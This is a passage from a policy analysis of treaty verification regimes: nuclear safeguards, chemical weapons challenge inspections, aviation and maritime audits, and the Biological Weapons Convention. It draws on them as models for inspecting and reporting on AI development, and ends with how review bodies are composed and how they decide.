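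The Board reported North Korea to the Security Council, which called on it to comply but imposed no penalties. In 1994 the United States negotiated a freeze of North Korea's reactors and postponed the question of the two sites. The inspectors never carried out the inspection they had asked for. North Korea left the NPT in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

In North Korea the inspectors did detect the problem, although the two cases are often described as the same failure. They compared the declaration with physical evidence, found that it was incomplete and identified where to look, but they could not get in. The refusal to admit them was itself informative, and Baker and colleagues suggest that an AI agreement could treat a failure to cooperate as a violation in its own right. That would settle what other governments may conclude from a refusal, but they would still have to decide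 how to respond.

### The Additional Protocol

The IAEA later acknowledged that before the Iraq case its system had focused mainly on what states declared, and that it needed new legal authority for some of the remedies. In May 1997 the Board approved a model Additional Protocol, a second agreement that supplements a state's existing one.

A state that joins must report on many activities that involve no nuclear material. These include research on the nuclear fuel cycle and the manufacture and export of sensitive technology, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2021). The state must also give inspectors multiple-entry visas valid for at least a year, so that visa processing cannot delay a visit. The Congressional Research Service (2017) adds that the state must report its approved ten-year plans for the fuel cycle. These reports give inspectors more to cross-check. If a company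 reports exporting special steel tubes to a country that has declared no use for them, inspectors can ask where the tubes went.

The new right of entry is called *complementary access*. Inspectors can use it to check that no undeclared material or activities are present, or to resolve questions about whether a declaration is correct and complete. They must normally give 24 hours' notice. If they are already at a declared site, they can ask to see another building there on two hours' notice, which closes the gap Iraq exploited at Tuwaitha.

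The Protocol gives the IAEA less power outside declared places than its reputation suggests. The IAEA can name any location, but there it may only take environmental samples, such as surface swabs, to look for traces of nuclear work. If a state cannot provide access, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA at a nearby location or by other means. Inspectors also may not check every declaration mechanically and are supposed to have a reason for checking one.

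Most governments read the NPT as not requiring states to join the Protocol, and a state that chooses to join can take years to do so. The Board approved Algeria's Protocol in 2004 and Algeria signed it in 2018, but it was still not in force at the end of 2024, according to the IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols*. Once a state has brought the Protocol into force, it can no longer decide case by case whether to admit inspectors. It must give them access for as long as its safeguards agreement lasts, which under the 1972 model is as long as it stays in the NPT.

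Iran signed the Additional Protocol in 2003 but never ratified it. It applied the Protocol provisionally for two periods, the second under the 2015 nuclear deal. After the United States left that deal, Iran told the IAEA in a letter of 15 February 2021 that it would stop applying the Protocol eight days later, according to a timeline by ABC 17 News. Inspectors lost the wider access the Protocol had given them but could still visit declared facilities under Iran's older safeguards agreement.

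### The chemical challenge procedure

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, gave inspectors broad rights from the start. It has 193 members, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), which compares security agreements that might serve as models for AI.

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention must declare any chemical weapons and related facilities they have had since 1946, according to *Fundamental Provisions* by NACWC, the Indian authority that carries out the Convention. They must also declare factories that handle listed chemicals above certain amounts. Many of these chemicals have ordinary uses, such as phosgene, which killed soldiers in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. Inspectors verify the declarations through routine visits, and they also monitor weapons stores and destruction plants with on-site instruments.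 These checks mostly test whether the declarations are accurate, and the Convention relies on members to raise suspicions about anything others have failed to declare.

Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member state with doubts about another's compliance can ask it for clarification, and the other state has ten days to answer. The first state can also ask through the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council, which passes on the request within 24 hours. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the council can seek another and have experts examine the available information. If the matter is still unresolved after 60 days, the first state can ask for a special session of the whole membership. A state should try to clarify the matter first where possible, but it may skip these steps and demand a challenge inspection immediately.

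Suppose State B suspects that State A is making nerve agent at a pesticide plant. B sends a request to the council and to the OPCW's director general, with a description of the site, the rule it believes A is breaking and the information behind its suspicion. The council can stop the inspection only within 12 hours and only by a large majority, if it finds the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention. Otherwise the director general sends a team that includes no nationals of A or B. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* sets the timetable:

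| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| at least 12 hours before arrival | the director general tells State A which site the team will inspect |
| arrival | the team enters the country and presents its mandate |
| 12 hours after arrival at the latest | State A begins recording vehicles that leave the site |
| 24 hours | State A accepts the boundary that B drew around the site, or has proposed another |
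| 36 hours | State A has taken the team to the boundary |
| 108 hours | State A gives the team access inside |

In a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the long wait before inspectors enter the site leaves time to negotiate its boundary, and the talks can continue for 72 hours at the site. If the inspected state and the inspection team still disagree, the state's proposed boundary becomes final, but it must enclose everything inside the boundary originally requested. In the meantime, the team can film the exits, inspect departing vehicles and take air and soil samples around the edge. The process is faster at most declared facilities, where the team reaches the boundary within 24 hours and enters after a briefing of no more than three hours.

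State A can therefore have five days between learning of the inspection and letting the inspectors in. That is little time to dismantle a production line and remove every chemical trace, especially with a team photographing the lorries for most of it. State A could still remove papers or a small sample, because people leaving the site and their private cars are exempt from inspection.

### Managed access

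Inside the boundary, State A and the team negotiate what the team will see. The rules, called *managed access*, let State A protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. It may put away sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off its computers. It can limit sample analysis to checking for listed chemicals or their breakdown products, so that the analysis does not reveal the formula of a legal pesticide. For a group of sensitive buildings, it can ask the inspectors to choose a certain number at random to enter. In exceptional cases, it can admit only one inspector to a room.

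Wherever A provides less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the place is unrelated to the suspected violation. If the team wants to know whether a covered machine is a chemical reactor, A might lift part of the cover or let an inspector look in from the doorway. A may take national security and its constitution into account, but may not use either to conceal a violation. The team's final report goes to every member and must assess how much access and cooperation A gave, including any obstruction.

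Managed access works best when the secret is physically separate from the evidence of a violation. The host can cover a missile to hide its shape while inspectors swab the floor to check whether anyone has handled nerve agent nearby. The two sides have far less room to bargain when the evidence of compliance is itself secret.

### Why no one has requested a challenge inspection

No member has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, even though the Center for Nonproliferation Studies called the right to demand one a key element of the treaty's verification regime.

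No member has requested a challenge inspection. The right to request one may deter violations, since a government considering a secret plant knows that any of 192 others could have inspectors at the gate within days, and may conclude that the plant isn't worth the risk. Members with lesser doubts can settle them by asking questions. On this reading, the absence of inspections is a sign of success. But there would also be no requests if every member had given up on challenge inspections, so the record alone can't show whether they deter violations.

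Governments openly accused Syria and Russia of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention, but none demanded a challenge inspection of either country. Syria joined in 2013, and OPCW investigators later concluded that its forces had used chemical weapons after that date. OPCW staff also spent years finding gaps in its declaration. The OPCW sent fact-finding missions rather than a challenge inspection, and in 2021 the members suspended some of Syria's rights. Britain accused Russia of using a nerve agent in Salisbury in 2018, and many governments blamed it for the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2020. Forty-five members used the Convention's procedure to question Russia about the Navalny case in 2021, and Russia replied with questions of its own.

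A government has several reasons to hesitate before requesting an inspection. It has to reveal information that may have come from a spy or an intercepted call. It also has to name a site, and Britain may not have known which Russian laboratory to name. If the team finds nothing, perhaps because the work has moved, the accused state can claim vindication. The council will also consider whether the request was abusive and whether the accuser should pay some of the cost. Each year without a request also makes the first one seem more hostile.

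These cases make me doubt that the procedure is working as intended. The right may still discourage states from building large fixed plants, which are easy to locate and hard to clean, but governments seem to regard it as unusable against a determined opponent. Similarly, the IAEA has not formally demanded a special inspection from an unwilling state since North Korea's refusal, even when Syria blocked its inquiry into a suspected reactor that Israel had bombed in 2007.

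Under the European inspections, by contrast, each country accepted a yearly quota, and the visits soon became routine. A new regime might therefore subject every member to some short-notice inspections each year, including those no one suspects, so that a visit doesn't imply an accusation.

### Exceptions in American law

The United States agreed to the challenge procedure but limited it in domestic law. The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 allows the president to refuse an inspection of any American facility if he determines that the inspection may threaten national security interests. American rules also prohibit sending samples abroad for analysis. If the owner of a site does not consent to a challenge inspection, officials need a criminal search warrant, which requires probable cause to suspect a crime.

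The warrant rule is fairly easy to defend, because the Convention expressly lets a state take account of its constitutional limits on searches. The president's power to refuse an inspection is harder to defend. The Convention lets a state protect national security by managing what inspectors see on site, but it makes no such exception to the duty to permit the inspection. A president who turned the team away would comply with US law but breach the treaty, since a state cannot use its own legislation to excuse a breach.

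No president has used the power to refuse an inspection, because no one has requested one. The power still weakens the regime, because any other government that wants to keep inspectors out can say it is only claiming the same right the United States reserved for itself. An inspection duty therefore depends on the laws that members pass to carry it out, and a new regime would need some way to examine those laws before a dispute arises.

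Nuclear safeguards in the United States have a different legal basis, because the NPT does not oblige the five nuclear powers it recognises to accept them. The American Additional Protocol, sent to the president for submission to the Senate with the analysis *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2002), allows the government to exclude activities of direct national security significance. NTI notes that the protocols of all five powers, and of India, differ significantly from the model protocol. Even where the IAEA does have access, the law as reproduced by CounselStack requires the government to first give the owner or occupant of the place written notice. Because the treaty itself contains the exceptions, the United States does not violate it by relying on them.

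### Nuclear safeguards in 2026

The IAEA reports that it applied safeguards in 190 states during 2024. Of these, 182 had comprehensive safeguards agreements, and 137 of the 182 also had the Additional Protocol. For 75 of the 137, the agency concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use, which requires confidence that nothing is undeclared. For another 61, it could vouch only for the declared material. The Protocol gives inspectors the means to check that a state's declarations are complete, but they may need years of work before they are satisfied. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* counts 47 states that had a comprehensive agreement in force but no Protocol.

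Iran's comprehensive agreement with the IAEA has been in force since 15 May 1974, according to the IAEA's *Agreement Between Iran and the International Atomic Energy Agency*. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in breach of its obligations because it had failed to explain traces of uranium at undeclared sites. The same day Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026). Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities on the day of the planned visit. The inspectors have still not seen the plant and do not know exactly where it is.

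The United States joined the attack, and at the end of June 2025 Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA under a new law, citing the agency's failure to condemn the strikes (Xinhua, *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council*, 2026). Some access returned, and in November Director General Rafael Grossi told the Board that inspectors had visited many of the undamaged facilities (IAEA, 2025). A second war began on 28 February 2026. According to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026), the only inspections in Iran in the quarter before the Board's November 2026 meeting were at the Bushehr power plant.

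The most serious gap concerns uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which is close to the roughly 90 per cent used in weapons. According to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms before the attacks, enough for ten weapons if enriched further. The IAEA believes that more than 200 kilograms remain at one site, but it can no longer say how much exists in total or where the rest is. Inspectors have lost track of the material for so long that they would have to reconstruct its history even if Iran readmitted them. This does not prove that Iran has diverted any of it.

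On 9 September 2026 the Board voted 23 to three, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years. Russia and China voted against, and both can veto any measure in the council. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the referral "an exercise in futility" (Khaleej Times, *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'*, 2026). In October Grossi told the council that Iran was legally obliged to grant access (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). By mid-November he was asking for less, and his report that month urged Iran to consider "incremental steps" (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*).

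Iran argues that its alleged non-compliance is a consequence of the attacks. That cannot be true of the Board's finding of June 2025, which came a day before the first bombs and concerned older questions. The attacks better explain the closed sites. The 1972 model agreement, which Iran's agreement follows, lets a state restrict access when unusual circumstances require it, and a war in which other states are bombing the facilities surely qualifies. But the state must then promptly work out with the IAEA how inspectors can still do their job. Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said in November that inspectors could not return to the damaged sites until the war had ended permanently and Iran's conditions had been met, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*. Those conditions include demands on the United States, which the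 IAEA has no power to satisfy.

Iran could also lawfully leave the NPT. A member can withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, and Iran's safeguards agreement would end with its membership. Governments that press Iran to honour the agreement have to consider that it might withdraw, as North Korea did, and that inspectors would then lose access to Bushehr as well.

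## When voluntary reporting becomes compulsory and when it does not

Governments have sometimes made voluntary reviews compulsory. Members of the UN's aviation agency did this with safety audits in 1999, and members of the UN's shipping agency did it with audits of maritime authorities in 2016. The International Monetary Fund made its checks on the largest financial systems compulsory in 2010. But members of the Biological Weapons Convention have exchanged voluntary reports since 1987, and the convention still has no inspections.

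*Hardening* is when a voluntary measure becomes one that states must carry out. There is little evidence in the record that this happens more or less by itself once reporting begins. Yet both those who fear hardening, such as Kratsios, and the many supporters of an AI inspectorate who are counting on it tend to assume that it does.

### The argument for starting with voluntary measures

The argument has three premises:

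1. When states report regularly, their officials develop a routine and build up shared data.
2. The routine and the data make stricter rules cheaper to adopt and weaken the resistance to them.
3. Once stricter rules are cheaper and meet less resistance, states accept them.

Suppose governments agree to report large AI training runs voluntarily. In the first year, Country A's ministry has to find out which companies do such runs, design a form and persuade the companies to fill it in. By the fifth year, it has staff who know the data centres and a file of past runs to compare with new ones. A legal duty to report would then add little work. Companies that already report might welcome the duty, because it would impose the same burden on competitors that don't.

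Belfield (2024) makes this argument for AI in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. He expects the first structures to "generate their own internal incentives and pressures" to close loopholes and stop free-riders. A company required to notify its government of a training run could later be required to assess the risks, and later still to get approval. Internationally, national AI safety institutes would begin with shared evaluations and eventually try inspecting data centres.

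Belfield's plan relies on a severe penalty as well as habit. States without certified regulation would be unable to import the most advanced chips. One of his starting points was President Biden's 2023 executive order, which required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. Trump revoked it in January 2025, which shows that a new government can remove a reporting duty before pressure to extend it has built up.

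### Aviation safety audits

Under the 1944 Chicago Convention, each government oversees its own airlines, following standards set by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). For almost fifty years ICAO did not systematically check how well governments did this. In January 1990 a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel on its approach to New York and crashed on Long Island, killing 73 people. Two years later the US Federal Aviation Administration began assessing foreign aviation authorities itself, and from 1994 it published the results. If an authority did not meet ICAO's standards, airlines from its country could not add flights to the United States.

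ICAO approved a voluntary programme in 1995. A government could request a confidential assessment of whether it had adequate laws, enough trained inspectors and a working system for licensing pilots and airlines. Assessment teams found serious deficiencies, but the governments that most needed an assessment did not have to request one. In November 1996 two airliners collided over India, killing 349 people. A year later the heads of national aviation authorities recommended compulsory audits. ICAO's Assembly approved them in 1998, and they began on 1 January 1999.

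The American assessments probably did more to bring about the change than any single crash, because they meant a government could expect to be audited in any case. It could choose between ICAO, where it had a vote, and a foreign regulator that could restrict its airlines. The voluntary programme helped by showing how common the deficiencies were, but it had been running for only about three years.

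The Assembly called the audits mandatory but also said that ICAO would carry them out with each state's consent, given by signing a memorandum. A government could refuse to sign, but other governments might then doubt that its airlines were safe. No new treaty was needed to make the audits hard to refuse, and the same was true of the inspections agreed in Stockholm in 1986.

### Audits of maritime authorities

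A merchant ship flies the flag of the country where it is registered, and that country must enforce the safety and pollution rules on board. Some governments collect the registration fees but do little to enforce them. This problem drew attention after the tanker *Erika* broke up off Brittany in 1999. In 2002 a group of governments proposed that the International Maritime Organization (IMO) audit its members much as ICAO did. Another tanker, the *Prestige*, sank off Spain later that year.

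The IMO adopted a voluntary audit scheme in December 2005. Auditors from other member states visited a volunteer's maritime administration, compared its laws and practice with the conventions it had joined, and asked it to fix any gaps. In 2009 the IMO's Assembly set a timetable for making the audits compulsory. Members wrote the audit requirement into the main shipping conventions in 2014, and it took effect on 1 January 2016.

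This case best supports the argument that voluntary schemes gradually become compulsory. No new disaster explains the 2009 decision, and by then a few dozen governments had found that they could tolerate an audit. But some members had wanted compulsory audits from the beginning and had accepted voluntary ones as a compromise. Their support for a strict scheme may have led to the voluntary stage rather than resulted from it.

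The IMO's rules for amending its conventions also helped. An amendment to the main safety convention takes effect unless objections come from more than a third of the parties, or from parties whose fleets make up at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. A government that did nothing therefore accepted the audits. Someone who shares Kratsios's worry could fairly point to this rule, though governments had knowingly agreed to it decades earlier.

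### Financial assessments

The IMF and the World Bank began their Financial Sector Assessment Program in May 1999, after the Asian financial crisis. A visiting team examines how a country supervises its banks and estimates how those banks would cope with a shock such as a deep recession. More than a hundred governments volunteered over the next decade. Neither the United States nor China had completed an assessment before the crisis of 2008, which began in the US mortgage market.

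That crisis forced the change. In November 2008, leaders of the G20, the group of major economies, promised that every member would undergo an assessment. In September 2010, the IMF's Executive Board made the part on financial stability compulsory every five years for 25 IMF members with large and closely connected financial systems. It stayed voluntary for other members. The Board attached the compulsory part to the regular consultations that the IMF's founding treaty already required, so no parliament had to ratify the change.

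Making the assessments compulsory fixed the problem of countries declining them, but not the risk that assessors would misjudge a country's financial system. Ireland had agreed to an assessment in 2006, and the IMF called the outlook for its financial system positive. Two years later the Irish government had to guarantee its banks.

### The Biological Weapons Convention and the rejected protocol

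The Biological Weapons Convention has banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons since 1975. Its drafters did not provide for inspections or for an organisation to run it. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed infected meat, and the other members had no agreed way to check.

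In 1986 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention decided to exchange information every year. Richard Guthrie's *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (CBW Events, 2025) reprints the decision, which says that members "are to implement" the measures "on the basis of mutual co-operation". Many members have never sent a report, and nobody penalises them, although the wording sounds like a duty. Experts designed the forms in 1987 for subjects such as high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease, and in 1991 the members added past weapons programmes, biological defence research, relevant laws and vaccine factories.

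The Soviet Union took part in the exchange while running an enormous secret weapons programme. Defectors exposed the programme, as Wasil and colleagues recount, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992. Russia, Britain and the United States then agreed to visit one another's non-military biological sites. The visits ended within a few years because the three could not agree on access to military sites. Russian teams had toured plants belonging to the drug company Pfizer, and those tours seem to have made American industry warier of inspectors.

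Meanwhile the members had asked experts whether verification was feasible, and in 1995 they began negotiating a legally binding protocol. By the spring of 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had produced a compromise text of about 200 pages. It would have required states to declare their most relevant laboratories and factories every year. International staff would have visited some of the declared sites, and members could have requested an investigation of a suspected breach. A permanent organisation would have run the system.

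On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that his government could not support the text, even with changes. He said it would not improve anyone's ability to verify compliance and would put biological defence work and companies' secrets at risk. The United States also feared that the text would weaken export controls on dangerous materials.

Mahley's point about verification was serious. A tank that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow anthrax, and its operators can clean it before visitors arrive. Inspections could therefore miss a cheating government that had prepared for them, and still expose the production methods of an honest company. But American negotiators had themselves pressed for limits on the visits to protect industry, and those limits weakened the text.

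Because the talks ran on consensus, the American refusal ended them. Guthrie argues in CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) that without the consensus rule the group could have carried on, as several delegations wanted at the time. It could have, but a protocol without the United States would have left out the world's largest biotechnology industry.

A few weeks after the refusal, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and senators, and five people died. Even this shock did not produce verification. In December 2001 the United States proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, and the members had to suspend their conference for a year.

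### Reporting on biological activities since 2006

In 2006 the members created an Implementation Support Unit with an initial staff of three. It collects and distributes the reports, reminds governments to send them, and publishes figures on participation. Nobody has asked it to judge the reports' contents, so it is closer to a secretariat than a standing review body.

Participation was low for a long time. Daniel Feakes, the unit's chief, said in a briefing transcribed by the United Nations (2025) that governments had submitted more than 2,300 reports by August 2025, which is an average of about 59 in each of 39 annual rounds. The annual number rose to 106 in 2023 and 113 in 2024, as CBW Events reported. By 9 December 2025 it had reached 117, or about 62 per cent of the 189 members. This was the sixth record in a row, according to CBW Events' *Slow reading* (2025), which also gave the count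 of 117.

Though small, the unit can probably claim some of the credit. It has held 55 training events since 2022, and the number of members that had never sent a report fell from 62 in 2020 to 35 in August 2025. But the forms have hardly changed since 1991, and Feakes reminded the members that the reports are no substitute for verification.

In 2022 the members put verification back on their agenda for the first time in two decades. They set up a working group on seven subjects and gave it 60 working days over four years for substantive talks. They also asked it to recommend two new mechanisms, one to review scientific developments and one to help members cooperate on peaceful uses of biology.

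The working group aimed to finish in December 2025, but by then it had agreed on about half of the draft report. In August 2026 the support unit calculated that delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 per cent of the text, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). One session remained, which UNODA's *Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention, Tenth Session* (2026) lists for 7 to 11 December 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement the process could implode and leave the members where they were in 2021.

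The percentage makes the group look closer to verification than it is. On verification, even if members accept it, the draft would only set up another working group, open to all members, to discuss what might replace the protocol that failed 25 years ago. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) explains that everything agreed so far is provisional until the members accept the whole document. In August the United States was still questioning the words "legally-binding", and delegates had not settled whether the future arrangements could be legally binding. Iran and Russia had objected to parts of the draft at earlier sessions.

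### The UN Register of Conventional Arms

The UN General Assembly created the Register of Conventional Arms in December 1991. Iraq had bought large quantities of weapons from many countries before it invaded Kuwait, and governments hoped that reporting arms sales would reveal the next build-up earlier. Each year they report their imports and exports of tanks, combat aircraft, warships and other major weapons. An importer's figures can be compared with the exporter's, which is more checking than the biological reports allow.

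More than 90 governments reported to the Register in the first round. Participation peaked at over 120 in the early 2000s and then fell to well below half that number. China stopped reporting for about a decade because the United States had listed its sales to Taiwan, which China does not regard as a state. Groups of experts have reviewed the Register every few years and added some weapons, but reporting remains voluntary.

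The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since 2014, requires its members to report annually and lets them submit the same information they give to the Register. So it could count as a case of voluntary reporting becoming compulsory through a separate treaty. But the United States never ratified it and Russia never signed it, so two of the largest exporters are not members. Many members also fail to report despite the legal duty, and the share that does report has fallen since the first years.

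### Routine, resistance and acceptance

The biological reports show that voluntary reporting can become routine. Between 2020 and 2025, 63 members reported every year, and Feakes said the first report is the hardest. But in many countries the routine is fragile. The support unit polled about 60 officials at a workshop in late 2024, and 42 per cent had been preparing reports for only one or two years. Almost half said they needed guidance or significant help.

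In almost forty years, the reports have done much less to create shared knowledge, partly because few officials read them regularly. In the same poll, 29 per cent of the officials never looked at other countries' reports, 30 per cent hardly ever did, and only 7 per cent did so regularly. About two-thirds of the reports submitted by August 2025 were closed to the public. *BWC confidence-building measures*, by Shearer, Potter and colleagues, also points to doubts about the reports' accuracy and a lack of analysis.

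The aviation, shipping and financial schemes differed from the start because governments that volunteered let outsiders visit, examine their work and record what was wrong with it. By the time members debated compulsory audits, they had evidence that audits found real problems and some experience of being visited. Voluntary reporting alone gives governments neither. There is good reason to include outside reviewers from the first year of a voluntary stage for AI, even if few states invite them.

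Voluntary reporting makes a duty to report easier to accept, but it does not necessarily reduce resistance to inspections, which impose a different burden. The United States had been submitting biological reports for more than a decade when it rejected the protocol. Its objections were about visitors inside laboratories and drug plants, and reporting had not resolved those concerns.

Voluntary measures can hinder binding verification. According to CBW Events, some members of the Biological Weapons Convention see voluntary transparency exercises as a distraction from formal verification, while others see them as a way to test ideas for it. The sceptics have a point, since a government that dislikes inspections can offer another voluntary exercise and appear cooperative. In February 2026 delegates were still split on whether every verification measure had to be legally binding, according to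 CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026). But if the sceptics insist that every measure be binding, they may block modest steps that would have been useful.

Sometimes reporting has to become compulsory before it can become routine. Feakes told the members that many of the officials who prepare the reports have no legal authority to demand information from other ministries and institutions. Compulsory reporting would give their governments a reason to pass a law granting that authority.

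A few governments can still prevent the change to compulsory reporting, even if resistance falls almost everywhere else. Since 2022 the biological convention's annual meetings have dealt only with procedure, because Russia objects to the terms on which observers take part. About a dozen delegations spoke about this in December 2025, and none explicitly supported Russia, according to CBW Events (2025), but this made no difference because the meetings decide by consensus. By contrast, the aviation and shipping agencies could go ahead without unanimity, and the IMF's Board could act for the whole membership.

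### Rival explanations

If habit doesn't explain why some measures hardened, other causes might. The table sets out the conditions in each case.

| Measure | Shock | Position of powerful states | Cost to governments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation audits | several crashes | United States restricted airlines from countries that failed its own assessment | moderate | compulsory in 1999 |
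| Maritime audits | oil spills before the voluntary stage | broad support | moderate | compulsory in 2016 |
| Financial assessments | crisis of 2008 | G20 leaders promised to take part | moderate | compulsory for 25 members in 2010 |
| Biological reports | Soviet programme exposed, anthrax letters | United States rejected the protocol | low for reports, high for inspections | still voluntary |
| Arms Register | Gulf War, before the Register began | no sustained pressure for a duty | low for most, higher for secretive buyers | still voluntary |

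A shock seems to speed up a change that powerful governments already support or are willing to consider. Shocks are the most popular explanation for why reporting becomes compulsory, and they fit the financial case well. The IMF had run voluntary assessments for a decade before it made some compulsory within two years of a crisis. But maritime audits became compulsory without a new disaster, and the anthrax letters produced no verification. After the letters, the American government wanted stronger defences against biological attack but did not think foreign inspectors would provide them.

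The position of powerful states fits all five cases better. No measure in the table became compulsory over the firm opposition of a major power, and in aviation the United States punished countries that fell short. The European inspections of 1986 likewise became possible once Gorbachev stopped opposing them. This explanation can become circular, though, if we infer what a government wanted from what it eventually accepted. The American case avoids this problem because the United States was restricting airlines years before the ICAO vote.

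How much governments risk by accepting a review also matters, and the measures that became compulsory were on the whole the less risky ones. The aviation and maritime auditors look at laws, staffing and procedures, which are rarely secret, and a government that does badly usually receives a list of things to correct. An inspector in a biological defence laboratory, by contrast, might see how a country plans to protect its soldiers.

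The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom developed a more general version of this point in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). Other scholars had observed that states keep most of their agreements without much enforcement. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom replied that states mostly sign agreements that require little of them. They called an agreement *deep* if it makes states act very differently from how they would without it. The deeper the agreement, the more a state gains by cheating, and the stronger the punishment needed to prevent it.

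A simple calculation shows the logic. A state that weighs only gains and losses will comply if

gain from cheating < chance of being caught × loss if caught

Suppose a state would gain 10 by cheating, has a one-half chance of being caught, and if caught would lose 30 from the other members' response. Its expected loss is 15, so it complies. If a stricter agreement raises the gain from cheating to 20, the state will cheat unless the others improve detection or punish harder. Its compliance under the old agreement is weak evidence of how it will behave under the new one.

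This kind of selection makes participation figures misleading. A country with no high-security laboratories and no vaccine industry can complete its biological report quickly and reveal nothing sensitive. If the 117 reports in 2025 came disproportionately from such countries, the record is weak evidence of how members would react to inspections. An AI agreement could have the same problem if most of the reporting states had no frontier developers.

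The argument is only a partial objection to the civil audits. Aviation audits have had consequences, because ICAO later began to publish more of the results, and other governments can use them when they decide which airlines to admit. A shallow scheme can become deeper if someone imposes penalties for failing it. In aviation, the United States had done this before ICAO's first audit.

### What a handful of cases can show

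Five cases can disprove a general rule. The biological reports show that voluntary reporting does not always become compulsory, however long states continue it. The maritime audits strongly suggest that the change can happen without a new disaster.

These five cases don't show how often voluntary measures become compulsory. People remember and write about schemes that became important or failed at something important, and most forgotten schemes probably stayed voluntary or lapsed. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude from three successes in five that an AI reporting scheme has a 60 per cent chance of becoming compulsory.

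It is also hard to tell which condition mattered more, because in all three civil successes the major powers were at least willing and the burden on states was moderate. The military cases help a little, since the European inspections of 1986 and the Additional Protocol of 1997 both opened sensitive places to outsiders. A heavy burden alone therefore does not prevent voluntary reporting from becoming compulsory when the major powers want it. But states joined the Additional Protocol one by one, and some with a great deal to hide stayed out.

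For AI, the civil record is most relevant to audits of how governments supervise their own developers, since ICAO and the IMO do similar audits. It is much less useful for predicting whether the United States or China would let foreign inspectors into a data centre. Such inspections would be closer to those in the biological protocol, which failed over access to laboratories and company secrets after six years of negotiation.

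## How standing bodies are composed and how they decide

Governments that agree to a review still have to decide who will carry it out, what vote can stop it and who will read the results. Rules that look minor can settle the outcome. The treaties on chemical weapons and nuclear tests both let a state request an inspection, but if the treaty's executive council were evenly split, the inspection would go ahead under the chemical weapons treaty and not under the nuclear test treaty.

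### The choices

Suppose again that Country A's January declaration does not match the notice it sent in March. Whether anyone asks about the difference depends first on who sits on the body. If the members are government delegates, one of them has to raise it, and a delegate whose country buys its chips from Country A may have instructions not to. Independent experts have no such instructions. States elect the 18 members of the UN Human Rights Committee, for instance, but they serve in a personal capacity. Such experts usually have other jobs, though, and cannot commit a government to anything. Permanent staff have time to compare every figure, but they depend on the governments that hire them.

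The agreement also has to say who may start a review. IAEA staff can start one themselves. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's challenge procedure, another member has to request it, which amounts to an accusation. Scheduling reviews on fixed dates avoids this because no member has to request them.

A standing body must also decide who sees the data. The IAEA keeps most of what a state declares from the other members, so a government that wonders whether its neighbour's plutonium accounts balance has to rely on the staff's conclusion. If a body circulated the declarations, every government could check them, but each state would write its own knowing that unfriendly governments would read it. Publication has a similar drawback. It lets outsiders act on the results, as governments do with aviation audits, but makes it harder for a state to correct a mistake quietly.

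Funding gives members another form of control. The United States pays roughly a quarter of the IAEA's regular budget and would do a lot of damage by withholding that money. Where every member must approve the budget, as in the OSCE, a single member can block it.

Governments that fear a body will outgrow its purpose can give its powers an end date, but the powers may then expire before they are needed. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Podvig and Woolf (2019) recount in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* that the right to inspect under the treaty ended in May 2001. Neither country could therefore use it when the United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned missile.

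A review body that finds a breach also needs somewhere to report it. The IAEA's Board can report a state to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a response. Pierre Goldschmidt and Bennett Ramberg proposed that a finding by the Board should trigger Security Council measures automatically, so no permanent member could veto them. But New Paradigms Forum's *The Promise and Problems of Security Council “Automaticity”* objects that this would move the real decision to the Board. Its members would in effect be voting on sanctions whenever they voted on the facts, and that would probably change how some of them judged the facts.

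Most of this is still open for AI. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review of 49 proposals for new bodies, lists the choice between consensus and majority voting, and the rules for updating a mandate, among the unanswered questions.

### The Standing Consultative Commission

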